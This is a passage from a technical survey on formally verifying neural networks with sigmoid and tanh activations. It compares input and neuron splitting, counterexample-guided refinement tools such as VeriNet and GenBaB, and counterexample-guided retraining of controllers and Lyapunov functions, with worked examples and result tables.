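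A · (s·w + 2K·w^β/G).

For one input, A is the number of boundary points. At the left end of the failing strip for τ = 0.29, interval arithmetic has K ≈ 0.84 and G ≈ 0.20, which gives an estimate of about nine undecided cells; the map above has ten. At the right end, the estimate is between seven and eight, and the map has eight. With linear bounds, the extra band shrinks as w² and soon becomes negligible compared with the mixed cells.

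Either way, the undecided share of the region falls in proportion to w, and better bounds thin the band only by a constant factor. The number of undecided cells grows as 1/w^(n−1), so halving every side halves the undecided share but doubles the number of undecided cells with two inputs and multiplies it by 32 with six. This growth continues even with second-order bounds, which do stop the growth of clusters around a minimum.

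The number of undecided cells can also show that the bounds are loose. A boundary that only rises or only falls crosses at most 199 cells of a 100 by 100 grid. The earlier work left 3,868 cells undecided on the emergency-braking map, so unless the boundary is very jagged, most of those cells were probably safe but the bounds were too loose to prove it.

### Few inputs and many inputs

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of positions and speeds. Shrinking the input region narrows every neuron's interval at once. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, choosing the cuts with a heuristic called ReCIPH, and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, another contest entry, splits both inputs and neurons.

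Input splitting fails on images. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, splitting each pixel's interval once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Splitting only a few pixels barely narrows the interval of a neuron that sums over all of them. If all pixels have equal weight in the sum, halving one pixel's interval narrows the neuron's interval by 1/1,568, or 0.06%. Halving the intervals of 100 pixels would narrow it by about 6% and create up to 2¹⁰⁰ boxes.

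Whether splitting the input region is practical depends on how many inputs vary independently, not on the size of the network's input layer. In Serrano and colleagues' lane-marker example, every camera image depends on only a distance and an angle, so there were only two intervals to split. For image classifiers with a separate interval for each pixel, tools split the ranges of hidden neurons instead. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this for sigmoid and tanh networks.

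### Cutting away the proven part of a box

When the basic loop fails to verify a box, it discards the box's linear bound, even though that bound may have proved the property on most of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound to shrink the region that still needs checking. If f(x) ≥ a·x + c on a box, the property already holds wherever a·x + c is positive, so only the part with a·x + c ≤ 0 needs more work. That part is usually not a box, so the paper's "relaxed clipping" replaces it with the smallest box that contains it.

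The largest value that one input can still take in this box is the solution of a·x + c = 0 with every other input set to whichever end of its interval makes a·x + c smallest. Suppose the bound on the unit square is f(x) ≥ x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5. With x₂ = 0, x₁ can be at most 0.5, and with x₁ = 0, x₂ can be at most 0.25. This step shrinks the box to an eighth of its area without running bound propagation again.

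The tool splits the box first and then clips each half using the parent's linear bound. In the two-neuron network with τ = 0.31, the bound on [0, 0.5] is g(x) ≤ 0.0689 + 0.6487x, which stays below 0.31 up to x ≈ 0.372. Clipping therefore removes [0, 0.25] and shrinks [0.25, 0.5] to [0.372, 0.5]. It also shrinks [0.5, 1] to [0.5, 0.680]. Bounding the two remaining intervals completes the proof after 7 boxes instead of 13.

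"Complete clipping" recomputes the intervals of hidden neurons subject to the inequality a·x + c ≤ 0, without enlarging the leftover part to a box. For each neuron this is a small linear program, which reduces to sorting n ratios when there is only one inequality. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues solve many of these programs in parallel on a graphics processor. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations, with about the same accuracy.

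They built both versions into αβ-CROWN and tested them on three sets of contest questions that tools usually solve by splitting inputs. The sets concern the stability of neural controllers (lsnc), collision avoidance for aircraft (acasxu) and networks inside computer systems (nn4sys):

| Questions | Boxes, no clipping | Boxes, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
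|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Clipping reduces the number of boxes on lsnc by 96% but the time by only 27%, because each box takes more work. On nn4sys, complete clipping halves the number of boxes but nearly doubles the time. Relaxed clipping is a safer default, since it was faster than no clipping on all three sets. All the variants verified the same 40 lsnc and 194 nn4sys questions. Clipping added only one question, on acasxu, which αβ-CROWN had failed to settle before the time limit and complete clipping settled in 6.9 seconds.

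The gains were larger on harder control problems. One involves a drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. The verifier has to prove that a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure whose decrease guarantees that the drone settles down, keeps falling across a wide range of states. αβ-CROWN without clipping timed out after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours, using 2.6 billion boxes, and complete clipping finished in about 22 hours, using 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

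A uniform grid of about a billion boxes is still coarse in six dimensions, because it halves each input's interval only five times.

Ren and colleagues instead save time by skipping boxes that will almost certainly fail. In the interval run for τ = 0.3003, every box around the peak fails for 16 rounds before the 17th succeeds, and the tool computes a bound in each round. Their method uses how fast the bound improves along a chain of cuts to predict where it will turn positive, jumps there, and corrects the guess if necessary. It reduced the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 questions about ReLU networks. They tested it on neuron splitting alone, but the method needs only bounds that mostly improve with each cut, and input splitting also produces such bounds.

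## Splitting inside the network with the help of spurious counterexamples

A verifier that can't split 784 pixels one by one can instead split the hidden neurons whose loose enclosures make the proof fail. It picks a neuron whose input z lies in [l, u], chooses a cut point p, and treats z ≤ p and z ≥ p as separate cases. As with boxes, proving the property in both cases proves it on the whole region. In each case the neuron has a narrower interval and therefore tighter bounding lines.

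### One cut for a ReLU, no last cut for tanh

On the interval [−1, 2], the best pair of lines around a ReLU encloses an area of 1.5. Splitting the interval at 0 reduces that area to zero, because the function is a straight line on each side. After a tool has split every ReLU, it no longer approximates any of them.

Tanh on the same interval behaves differently. The table gives the area between the smallest-area lines after a single cut:

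| Cut at | Left piece | Right piece | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cut | | | 1.111 |
| 0, the inflection point | 0.081 | 0.559 | 0.640 |
| 0.10, where the output is halfway between its end values | 0.100 | 0.474 | 0.574 |
| 0.50, the middle | 0.143 | 0.203 | 0.346 |
| 0.87, the best point | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.248 |

A cut at 0 separates the part of tanh that bends upward from the part that bends downward, but it leaves the hard stretch in one piece. Tanh is nearly straight around 0, and most of its bending on this interval happens further right.

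More cuts keep shrinking the total area but never bring it to zero. With n equal pieces the area is about 1.7/n², which is 0.03 for eight pieces and 0.0004 for 64. Cases also multiply across neurons, so cutting 20 neurons into eight pieces each produces about 10¹⁸ combinations. A tool therefore has to choose carefully which neuron to cut and, unlike with ReLU, where to cut it.

### Refining the approximation where it failed

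When a proof fails, the approximation contains a point that breaks the property, and that point holds information about what went wrong. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a loop that researchers first developed for checking ordinary hardware and software, uses it as follows:

1. Replace the network with an approximation that allows everything the network can do, and more.
2. Search the approximation for a violation. If there is none, the property is verified.
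3. Run the real network on the violating input. If the property fails there too, the answer is "violated".
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Tighten the approximation so that it excludes this point, and return to step 2.

In the two-neuron network g(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) with τ = 0.31, the spurious counterexample is x = 0.669, where the separate enclosures allow an output of 0.5487. The first neuron's enclosure is exact at that point, but the chord under the second neuron is 0.262 too low, so the second neuron is the one to split, at 0.669.

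With that cut, the case x ≥ 0.669 has a bound of 0.3001, which settles it. The case x ≤ 0.669 has a bound of 0.3251, reached at x = 0.487, which is spurious again. A second cut at 0.487 brings both of its halves below 0.31 and completes the proof. Other rules for placing the cut do slightly worse here, if the tool always cuts the second neuron in the case with the highest bound:

| Where to cut | First cut | Highest bound | Second cut | Highest bound |
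|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the spurious point | 0.669 | 0.3251 | 0.487 | 0.3028 |
| Where the output is halfway | 0.526 | 0.3502 | 0.914 | 0.3055 |
| Where the area is smallest | 0.90 | 0.3640 | 0.49 | 0.3093 |
| In the middle | 1 | 0.3820 | 0.5 | 0.3117 |

Only the middle rule needs a third cut. This network has one input, so cutting the second neuron amounts to cutting the input. In an image classifier, the same cut would divide the region along a slanted surface that depends on every pixel.

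### From a finer staircase to a single kink

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this loop to networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. Their tool, NeVer, replaces the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes of width p. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box. HySAT, a solver for arithmetic constraints, then searches the staircase network for a violation. If the violation is spurious, NeVer divides p by a fixed factor for every neuron and tries again. Pulina and Tacchella call their method counterexample-triggered because the counterexample triggers the refinement but doesn't determine where it happens.

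They tested it on a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's hand from six joint angles. The property is that the prediction stays within a given distance of zero:

| Limit (metres) | Answer | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 | violated | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.45 | violated | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.55 | violated | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | verified | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.60 | verified | 1 | 0.79 |
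| ±0.65 | verified | 1 | 0.80 |

The output's true extreme lies somewhere between 0.55 and 0.575, and the work peaks on either side of it, where the margin is thinnest. (Pulina and Tacchella also put the spurious points into the training data.)

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) introduced VeriNet in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. It splits one neuron at a time, because refining every neuron at once is impractical in a large network. For each wrong class, VeriNet solves a linear program to search for an input at which the bounds would let that class win. If the input is spurious, VeriNet starts a gradient search from it, on the reasonable assumption that real violations are likely to be near points where the approximation is weak. If the gradient search finds no real violation, VeriNet splits a neuron.

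VeriNet uses an impact score to choose which neuron to split. While carrying the bounds forward, it records how much each hidden neuron's enclosure could shift each output. The score adds up the shifts that would lower the correct class or raise a wrong class that has not been ruled out. Shifts in the correct class are weighted by the number of those wrong classes, since a better bound on the correct class helps against all of them. VeriNet cuts a ReLU at 0 and an S-shaped neuron where its output is halfway between its end values. It adds the cut as a constraint to the linear program and uses it to narrow the neuron's interval. VeriNet uses the spurious point to help find real counterexamples, but not to choose the split.

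With this search, VeriNet found every violation in its comparison with an older tool, Neurify, on fully connected ReLU networks for handwritten digits. Each took under a second, and only one required splitting. Neurify timed out after an hour on several of them. On a sigmoid and a tanh network with 3,000 hidden neurons each, VeriNet verified more images than DeepPoly, but Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this mainly to better lines rather than to splitting.

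*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) was the first of the three to use the spurious point to choose where the approximation changes. The goal was to verify classifiers against fog, rotation and other changes that no simple formula describes. For each type of change, they trained a generator, a network that produces an altered image from an image and eight numbers, and connected it to the classifier. The region to verify is a range of those eight numbers. The generator ends in one sigmoid per pixel value, 784 for the digits and 3,072 for the small colour photographs, and the rest of the network uses ReLU.

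The method first bounds each sigmoid with DeepPoly's two lines and passes the problem to the solver Marabou. When Marabou returns a spurious counterexample, some sigmoids have an input p and an output q for which the point (p, q) is not on the curve. For such a sigmoid, the method adds a bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve at p. The bound goes below the curve if the point is below it, and above the curve if the point is above it. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude the point. The two chords that meet at x = 0.669 in the two-neuron example are a bound of this kind.

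Correcting one sigmoid is enough to exclude the counterexample, but correcting all of them would overload the solver. The method therefore adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. In a small test on ten digit questions, these settings solved all ten, while starting at 50 and multiplying the limit by 1.5 each round solved seven.

To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues looked for the largest range δ of the eight numbers over which each method could prove that the label stays the same. They used six combinations of generator and classifier for sheared digits and four for foggy photographs, with 100 images each and 20 minutes per attempt. Compared with Marabou using only the original lines, refinement raised the average δ by 5% to 13%. Average running times also rose, from 8–76 seconds to 58–192 seconds, partly because δ was larger.

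They also tried putting segmented bounds around every sigmoid from the start. With two segments per bound, the average δ on the digits was smaller than with targeted refinement in all six combinations, and smaller than with no refinement in five. Three segments did better than two in only one combination. Most of the added precision was where it didn't help, and the solver still had to process it.

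How much the method could verify depended heavily on the type of change. For 100 images each:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (digits) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation (digits) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (digits) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Blur (photographs) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog (photographs) | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These counts don't separate images on which the classifier really fails from those on which the method ran out of time.

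On 35 sigmoid questions from the 2021 verification contest, αβ-CROWN alone solved 29, and running Wu and colleagues' method on the remaining six solved one more. αβ-CROWN did not reach its five-minute limit on any question in the contest. At that time it could not split a sigmoid, so it had no other method to use once its bounds failed.

### GenBaB: stored bounds and a table of cuts

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends αβ-CROWN to split neurons with curved activations. It runs branch and bound on the intervals of hidden neurons instead of on input boxes. In each round it takes a batch of unsolved cases, picks one neuron and one cut point for each, and bounds the two resulting parts on a GPU. GenBaB does not use spurious counterexamples.

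To choose the neuron, GenBaB estimates what each possible cut would do to the final bound. Running full bound propagation for every candidate would take too long, so it relies on a shortcut. The initial pass has already produced, for every hidden neuron, two linear functions of the network's inputs that enclose the neuron's input. GenBaB stores them. To score a cut it then:

1. draws new lines for the neuron in each half,
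2. uses them to update the linear bound on the margin function at that neuron's layer,
3. substitutes the stored functions, which takes the bound straight to the network's inputs without passing through the layers between,
4. evaluates the result over the input region.

Shi and colleagues compare it with an older rule, BaBSR, which stops one layer back and ignores the linear terms that remain. They adapt BaBSR to curved activations and use that version as the baseline in their experiments.

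GenBaB computes its cut points before verification starts. For every interval with ends between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries possible cuts and records the one that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines. This takes 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 for tanh, and Shi and colleagues report a table size of 4 megabytes. During verification, the tool looks up the nearest interval and cuts in the middle if the table has no valid entry. For tanh on [−1, 2] with smallest-area lines, the entry would be about 0.87.

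A cut does more than tighten one neuron's lines. It also excludes some inputs, and bound propagation would otherwise overlook that. Suppose the tool cuts the second neuron of g at 1 and considers the case x ≥ 1. With a tangent at x = 1 for the first neuron and the new chord for the second, the bound is

g(x) ≤ 0.2024 − 0.0611(x − 1).

If the tool maximises this over the whole region [0, 2], it gets 0.2636 at x = 0, an input that the case excludes. Since x − 1 is never negative in this case, adding β(x − 1) with any β ≥ 0 never lowers the upper bound there, so the bound stays valid. Choosing β = 0.0611 cancels the slope and gives 0.2024, the exact maximum of g for x ≥ 1. β is a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint x ≥ 1, and αβ-CROWN tunes one such multiplier for every cut. If the tool enforces the cuts in this way, the convergence argument for input splitting also applies to neuron splitting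 when the margin is positive.

To save time, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it splits. The other hidden neurons keep their intervals from the initial pass, even though splitting a neuron in an early layer would narrow the intervals of many neurons in later layers.

### What GenBaB gained

Shi and colleagues trained networks for small colour photographs to resist attacks, with perturbations of one brightness step (1/255). They removed every question that plain CROWN could prove and every question on which an attack found a violation, and kept 100 hard ones per network. Each question had a limit of 300 seconds. Adding up their results by activation function gives:

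| Activation | Questions | No splitting | Baseline splitting | New scoring | New scoring and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 300 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

Which neuron is split matters far more than where it is cut. For sigmoid and tanh together, splitting with the baseline rule solved 23 more questions than no splitting, the new scoring added another 71, and the table of cut points added four. Shi and colleagues describe the table's improvement as noticeable on many models, which is fair for GELU, where it solved 17 more, but not for sigmoid and tanh.

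GenBaB's gains shrink as networks grow. It raised the number of solved questions from 28 to 58 on a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, but only from 16 to 24 with layers of 500. On tanh networks with layers of 100, the number rose from 25 to 49 with four layers and from 6 to 10 with six. GenBaB still helps at the larger perturbation of 8/255, where Shi and colleagues report an increase from 16 to 37 on the smaller sigmoid network and from 11 to 19 on the corresponding tanh network.

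Splitting helps less on the eight older digit networks used to evaluate PRIMA. Shi and colleagues did not train these networks, which had not been trained for robustness. Out of 800 images, αβ-CROWN verified 553 without splitting and 585 with GenBaB. Attacks broke 34, which leaves 181 undecided. On the 9×100 sigmoid and 6×100 tanh networks, splitting verified no additional images. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds on the remaining images are too loose for splitting to verify them within the time limit.

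Some of the larger gains come from networks in which the curved functions aren't the main obstacle. On four small vision transformers, GenBaB raised the number of questions proved from 22 to 242, out of 300 that attacks had left open. Splitting only the ReLU neurons was enough to prove 235. In a benchmark on electric power grids, the constraints contain sines, sigmoids and products. GenBaB proved all 22 questions that had no known violation, compared with 21 when it split only ReLU neurons with the same scoring and 16 without splitting.

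### Does the spurious point choose better splits?

Wu and colleagues' method and GenBaB have four sigmoid networks in common, all for handwritten digits. The counts below are out of the first 100 test images, and the last column is the number on which an attack found no violation:

| Network | PRIMA | PRIMA with refinement | αβ-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
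| 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| 9×100 | 57 | 96 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Convolutional | 56 | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |

The method's most impressive result, proofs for 96 of 100 images, can't be right. Shi and colleagues found violations on eight of those images, so at least four of the proofs are false. Wu and colleagues prove that their refinement step is sound, so the error is probably in the implementation or the solver rather than the idea. The 2023 version of Marabou also produced false proofs on another benchmark.

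On the other three networks, refinement added 30 verified images and GenBaB added 19, but refinement started from much weaker bounds and had more room to improve. The time limits and hardware also differ. GenBaB still verified more images in total on all three, probably because αβ-CROWN's starting bounds are better. These differences make the comparison weak evidence on whether using spurious counterexamples to choose splits works better than using a scoring rule.

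Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, make the best case for using spurious counterexamples to choose which neuron to split. They consider two ReLU neurons with the same weight in the output. Neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, so a rule that prefers wide intervals splits A. But suppose the spurious counterexample gives A an input of 8 and B an input of 0. A's upper line, 0.9z + 1.8, is then 1 above the true output, while B's, 0.5z + 2, is 2 above. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much of the error that allowed the spurious counterexample.

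Their method multiplies this gap by a sensitivity taken from the linear bounds and splits the neuron with the highest product. It uses the corner of the region where the linear bound on the margin function is lowest as the spurious point, which avoids solving a linear program. They built the rule into αβ-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter times than established rules on digits and photographs, but they tested only ReLU networks.

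That shortcut may not transfer well to tanh, because it always returns a corner of the region. In the two-neuron network, the best linear bound on [0, 2] is flat, so the shortcut would pick x = 0 or x = 2. At both corners the second neuron's chord is exact and the first neuron's tangent is about half a unit too high, so the rule would split the first neuron. The case that contains x = 0.669 would then keep its bound of 0.5487 unless the tool also recomputes the second neuron's interval. Splitting a ReLU neuron, even a poorly chosen one, at least removes that neuron's error permanently. For S-shaped neurons, the point from a linear program takes longer to compute but could be worth the time, especially as it also suggests where to cut.

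Wu and colleagues' experiment with segments around every sigmoid is the closest to a controlled test on S-shaped neurons, and it supports refining a few neurons rather than all of them. But GenBaB also refines only a few, and nobody in this line of work has compared its scoring with a spurious-point rule inside the same tool on sigmoid or tanh networks. Combining the two looks more promising than choosing between them. A score like GenBaB's could pick the neuron, and the spurious point could determine where to split it. The ablations suggest that placing the split this way would bring a modest gain at most.

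*BernBRS* (2026) does something similar for another smooth activation, built from Bernstein polynomials, whose shape the network learns during training. It starts at the centre of an undecided box and takes up to 30 steps towards the region that its bounds can't rule out. It uses the resulting point to choose which output condition to work on, the undecided one with the widest gap between its bounds. It splits the neuron's interval at the activation's critical point closest to the middle, or in the middle if there is none.

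Tools also differ in which waiting cases they examine first. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) starts with the cases most likely to contain a real counterexample, and *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising cases against less explored ones. Both split ReLU neurons. The order hardly matters when the property is true, because the tool has to prove every case anyway. When the property is false, the order could matter more with S-shaped neurons than with ReLU. A case that contains a violation can never be proved, and with curved neurons a tool can keep splitting it until time runs out unless it finds the violating input first.

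## Retraining on counterexamples

Splitting can only settle questions about the network as it stands. If the property really is false somewhere, the best a tool can do is find a failing input or mark out where the failures lie, and then someone has to change the network. The usual method is counterexample-guided retraining:

1. Train the network on sampled inputs, with a penalty for every input that breaks the property.
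2. Run a verifier on the whole region. If it proves the property, stop.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, add it to the training data, together with some points near it.
4. Retrain and go back to step 2.

Control engineers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a name that comes from automatic programming. Unlike the refinement loops of the previous section, which keep the network and tighten the approximation, this loop changes the network. Training uses only individual points, so it can't prove anything, and the guarantee comes entirely from step 2. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) states that a loop that uses a verifier produces a safe result if it terminates.

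Step 3 adds nearby points because a network tends to overfit a single new example. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) found that adding one or two counterexamples at a time often led to a long sequence of new ones close together, so they add 20 random points near each counterexample. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also uses 20 extra points, made by adding random noise to the counterexample. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a tool for ReLU networks, gets many counterexamples from each verification run and moves each one to the worst violation nearby before retraining.

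### One extra data point for a robot arm

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella tried retraining their robot-arm network, which has three hidden sigmoid neurons and was trained on 141 examples. Every position in the training data is within 0.35 metres of zero, but the tightest range their tool could prove for the network's predictions was ±0.575 metres. They added the verifier's spurious counterexamples to the training data.

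In their first experiment, a simulator of the arm supplied the correct position for each new point. They retrained the network with one added point, then with a second. As a control, they trained ten networks in each round with a random point in place of the spurious one:

| Training data | Proved range | Range for the ten controls |
|---|---|---|
| Original 141 examples | ±0.575 | |
| One spurious point added | ±0.4 | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
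| Second spurious point added | ±0.355 | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

Two extra examples brought the proved range almost down to the range of the data, and no control did better than the spurious point in either round. The label explains much of this, because the network was wrong at the first spurious point. It predicted 0.484, which is within ±0.575, but the true position was 0.17. That error of 0.31 metres is more than twice the largest error in cross-validation, 0.123.

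Retraining on counterexamples requires labels, which aren't always available. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) lists this as a drawback, since getting the labels may mean collecting more data. Pulina and Tacchella's second experiment avoids the problem by labelling each spurious point with the network's own output. After three rounds, the tool proved a range of ±0.45 but could not prove ±0.425. The evidence for this version is weaker because the best of the ten random controls had already reached ±0.47, and training a network on its own predictions adds no new information about the arm. Some of the gain may be variation between training runs.

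Retraining without refining the staircase still proved ±0.45, but it took 36 rounds and 59 seconds, and the added points amounted to about a quarter of the original data, which risks overfitting. Retraining on one more example sometimes left the tool unable to confirm a range it had proved before, so each round has to verify the whole region again.

### Training a controller together with its proof

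The loop fits control problems well because there the property can serve as the training loss, and no labels are needed. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V at the same time. V assigns a number to every state of the system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the resting state.
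- V is positive at every other state in the region.
- V decreases over time from every other state, when the system moves under the controller.

A system that meets these conditions settles at the resting state. V is a two-layer tanh network. Chang and colleagues rule out ReLU because the third condition involves the slope of V, and a ReLU network has no defined slope at its kinks. The controller starts from a standard linear design, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which is reliable only close to the resting state.

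The training loss averages two penalties over the sampled states, one for how far V is below zero and one for how fast V is rising, and adds the square of V at the resting state. dReal then searches the region, excluding a small ball around the resting state, for a state where V is zero or negative or is not decreasing. An "unsat" answer proves that V is positive and decreasing everywhere in the region outside the ball. A δ-sat answer comes with a state, which is added to the training data. That state may be spurious, but this can't make the final proof wrong, because the state is used only for training, where the loss penalizes it like any other sample.

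Chang and colleagues report four systems, with times that are presumably in seconds:

| System | State variables | Training time | dReal time | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 |

The iterations are probably training steps. Chang and colleagues do not separately report how many times the loop went from training to dReal and back. dReal took 7% or less of the total time on every system, so training took nearly all the rest.

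For the pendulum, the proof covers all states within a distance of 6 from rest. Chang and colleagues say that their regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which the system is certain to settle, are 300% to 600% larger than those of the LQR design. For the ducted fan and the balancing robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those two proofs establish something a little weaker than the three conditions above.

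Abate and colleagues use squares instead of tanh as the activation function. Every query then involves only polynomials, so a solver can decide it exactly and every counterexample is genuine. In their worked example, they use a network with two hidden neurons to prove stability within a circle of radius 100. The network fails at one point, fails at another after retraining, and passes in the third round. In their comparison on four small polynomial systems, Neural Lyapunov Control, which uses tanh, succeeded within a radius of 1 and timed out on larger regions, while their method reached a radius of at least 100 on all four.

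Exact answers didn't make the loop reliable, though. Abate and colleagues allow 100 rounds and 30 seconds per verification. On a circle of radius 500, a one-layer network with 50 neurons succeeded in 12 seconds and one with 200 neurons took 372 seconds, while two neurons were too few to finish. None of their five two-layer networks finished at a radius of 200 or more. They say they can't guarantee termination.

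The tanh version is still in use. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies it to systems whose equations are partly unknown and have to be estimated from measurements. Hu, Liu and Wang rescale every state variable to lie between −1 and 1, because tanh is nearly flat further out and training stalls there. They add training points by searching for the states with the worst violations and by taking the counterexamples that the solver returns. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a review by researchers in this field, calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive and says that it "surprisingly works" on many kinds of problem.

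### Tightening an error bound step by step

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use the same loop to strengthen a true property. They train a network to approximate a function of time and state whose sign determines which states a system can reach within a given time. This function solves a differential equation. If the network's error in the equation stays under a limit everywhere, its values are within a known distance ε of the true ones, so the true reachable set lies inside a slightly enlarged version of the learned one. dReal searches for a time and state where the error exceeds the limit.

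Their example is an object whose acceleration is the control input. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons with sine activations, so it isn't an S-shaped network, although dReal handles sine much as it handles tanh. Each time a proof succeeds, they reduce ε by 10% and try again:

| Step | ε | Training (s) | Verification (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | Certified |
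| 2 | 0.27 | none | 22 | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | none | 237 | Counterexample |

Between steps 2 and 3 they retrained the network with 10% of the samples drawn near the counterexample. This repaired the failure, and the same network then passed at 0.243 without further training. After step 5, retraining could not bring the error below the new limit even on the sampled points, so the final certified value is 0.243. dReal was still giving answers at that stage, so the obstacle was the network or the way they trained it. The function being approximated is −0.5 at the centre of the starting set, so an error of 0.243 is coarse.

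Proofs took between 1,367 and 5,537 seconds here, but the two counterexamples took 22 and 237. In total, dReal ran for nearly ten times as long as the training in the table, whereas in Neural Lyapunov Control training took longer than verification. A round that ends in a counterexample therefore takes the verifier little time, and the longest round is usually the last.

### Does the loop have to end?

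*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) treats repair as robust optimisation, which means optimising under a constraint that must hold for every value of some uncertain quantity. Here the objective is to keep the network's performance as good as possible, and the constraint is that the margin function is at least zero at every input in the region. This gives infinitely many constraints, one per input. Each round of the repair loop enforces only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far, and the verifier then looks for the input in the region that violates the margin constraint most.

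If the loop ends, the result is also optimal. The last network was the best one that satisfied a few of the constraints, and the verifier has shown that it satisfies all of them, so no better network can satisfy them all. (Where training finds only a local optimum, the result is locally optimal.) Termination depends on the model:

| Model and region | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, region bounded by flat faces | Yes |
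| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, box | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | Open |
| Neural network, unbounded region | No |
| Any of these, if the verifier may return any counterexample | No |

The two positive results assume that the property is linear in the output, and they have the same proof. The output of a linear model or a single neuron is monotonic in each input, so the worst input is always at a corner of the region. A region has finitely many corners, and a corner can't fail again once the loop has added it to the training data. Boetius and colleagues therefore skip the loop for linear regression models inside a database index by writing down the constraints for all the corners at the start. With the tighter of two error limits, this repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% for the counterexample-guided method *SpecRepair* (2021).

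In a network with a hidden layer, the worst input can be anywhere inside the region, and it can move whenever the weights change. For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues construct a small ReLU network in which each counterexample lies further out than the last and the weights grow without limit. That construction doesn't work in a bounded region, but nobody has proved that retraining on counterexamples always terminates in that case.

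### Chasing the peak of the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network shows how a moving worst input can keep the loop going. With τ = 0.29, the property fails on an interval around the peak of g. Suppose that retraining can change only the first output weight, a, so that the network becomes

g(x) = a·tanh(2x) − tanh(x),

and that it lowers a from 1 by no more than it has to. The first counterexample is x = 0.53, where the output is 0.30028. To bring this output down to exactly 0.29, the weight has to be

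a = (0.29 + tanh(0.53)) / tanh(1.06) = 0.77538 / 0.78566 ≈ 0.98691.

The output at 0.53 is now acceptable, but lowering a has also moved the peak. The peak is where tanh²(x) = √(a² + 4a) − 1 − a, which puts it at x ≈ 0.52456 for the new weight. The output there is 0.290024, so the property still fails by about 0.00002. If the verifier returns the new peak each time, the rounds go like this:

| Retraining | Counterexample used | New a | New peak | Excess over 0.29 |
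|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 0.530638 | 0.0103 |
| First | 0.53 | 0.986912 | 0.524561 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second | 0.524561 | 0.986881 | 0.524547 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
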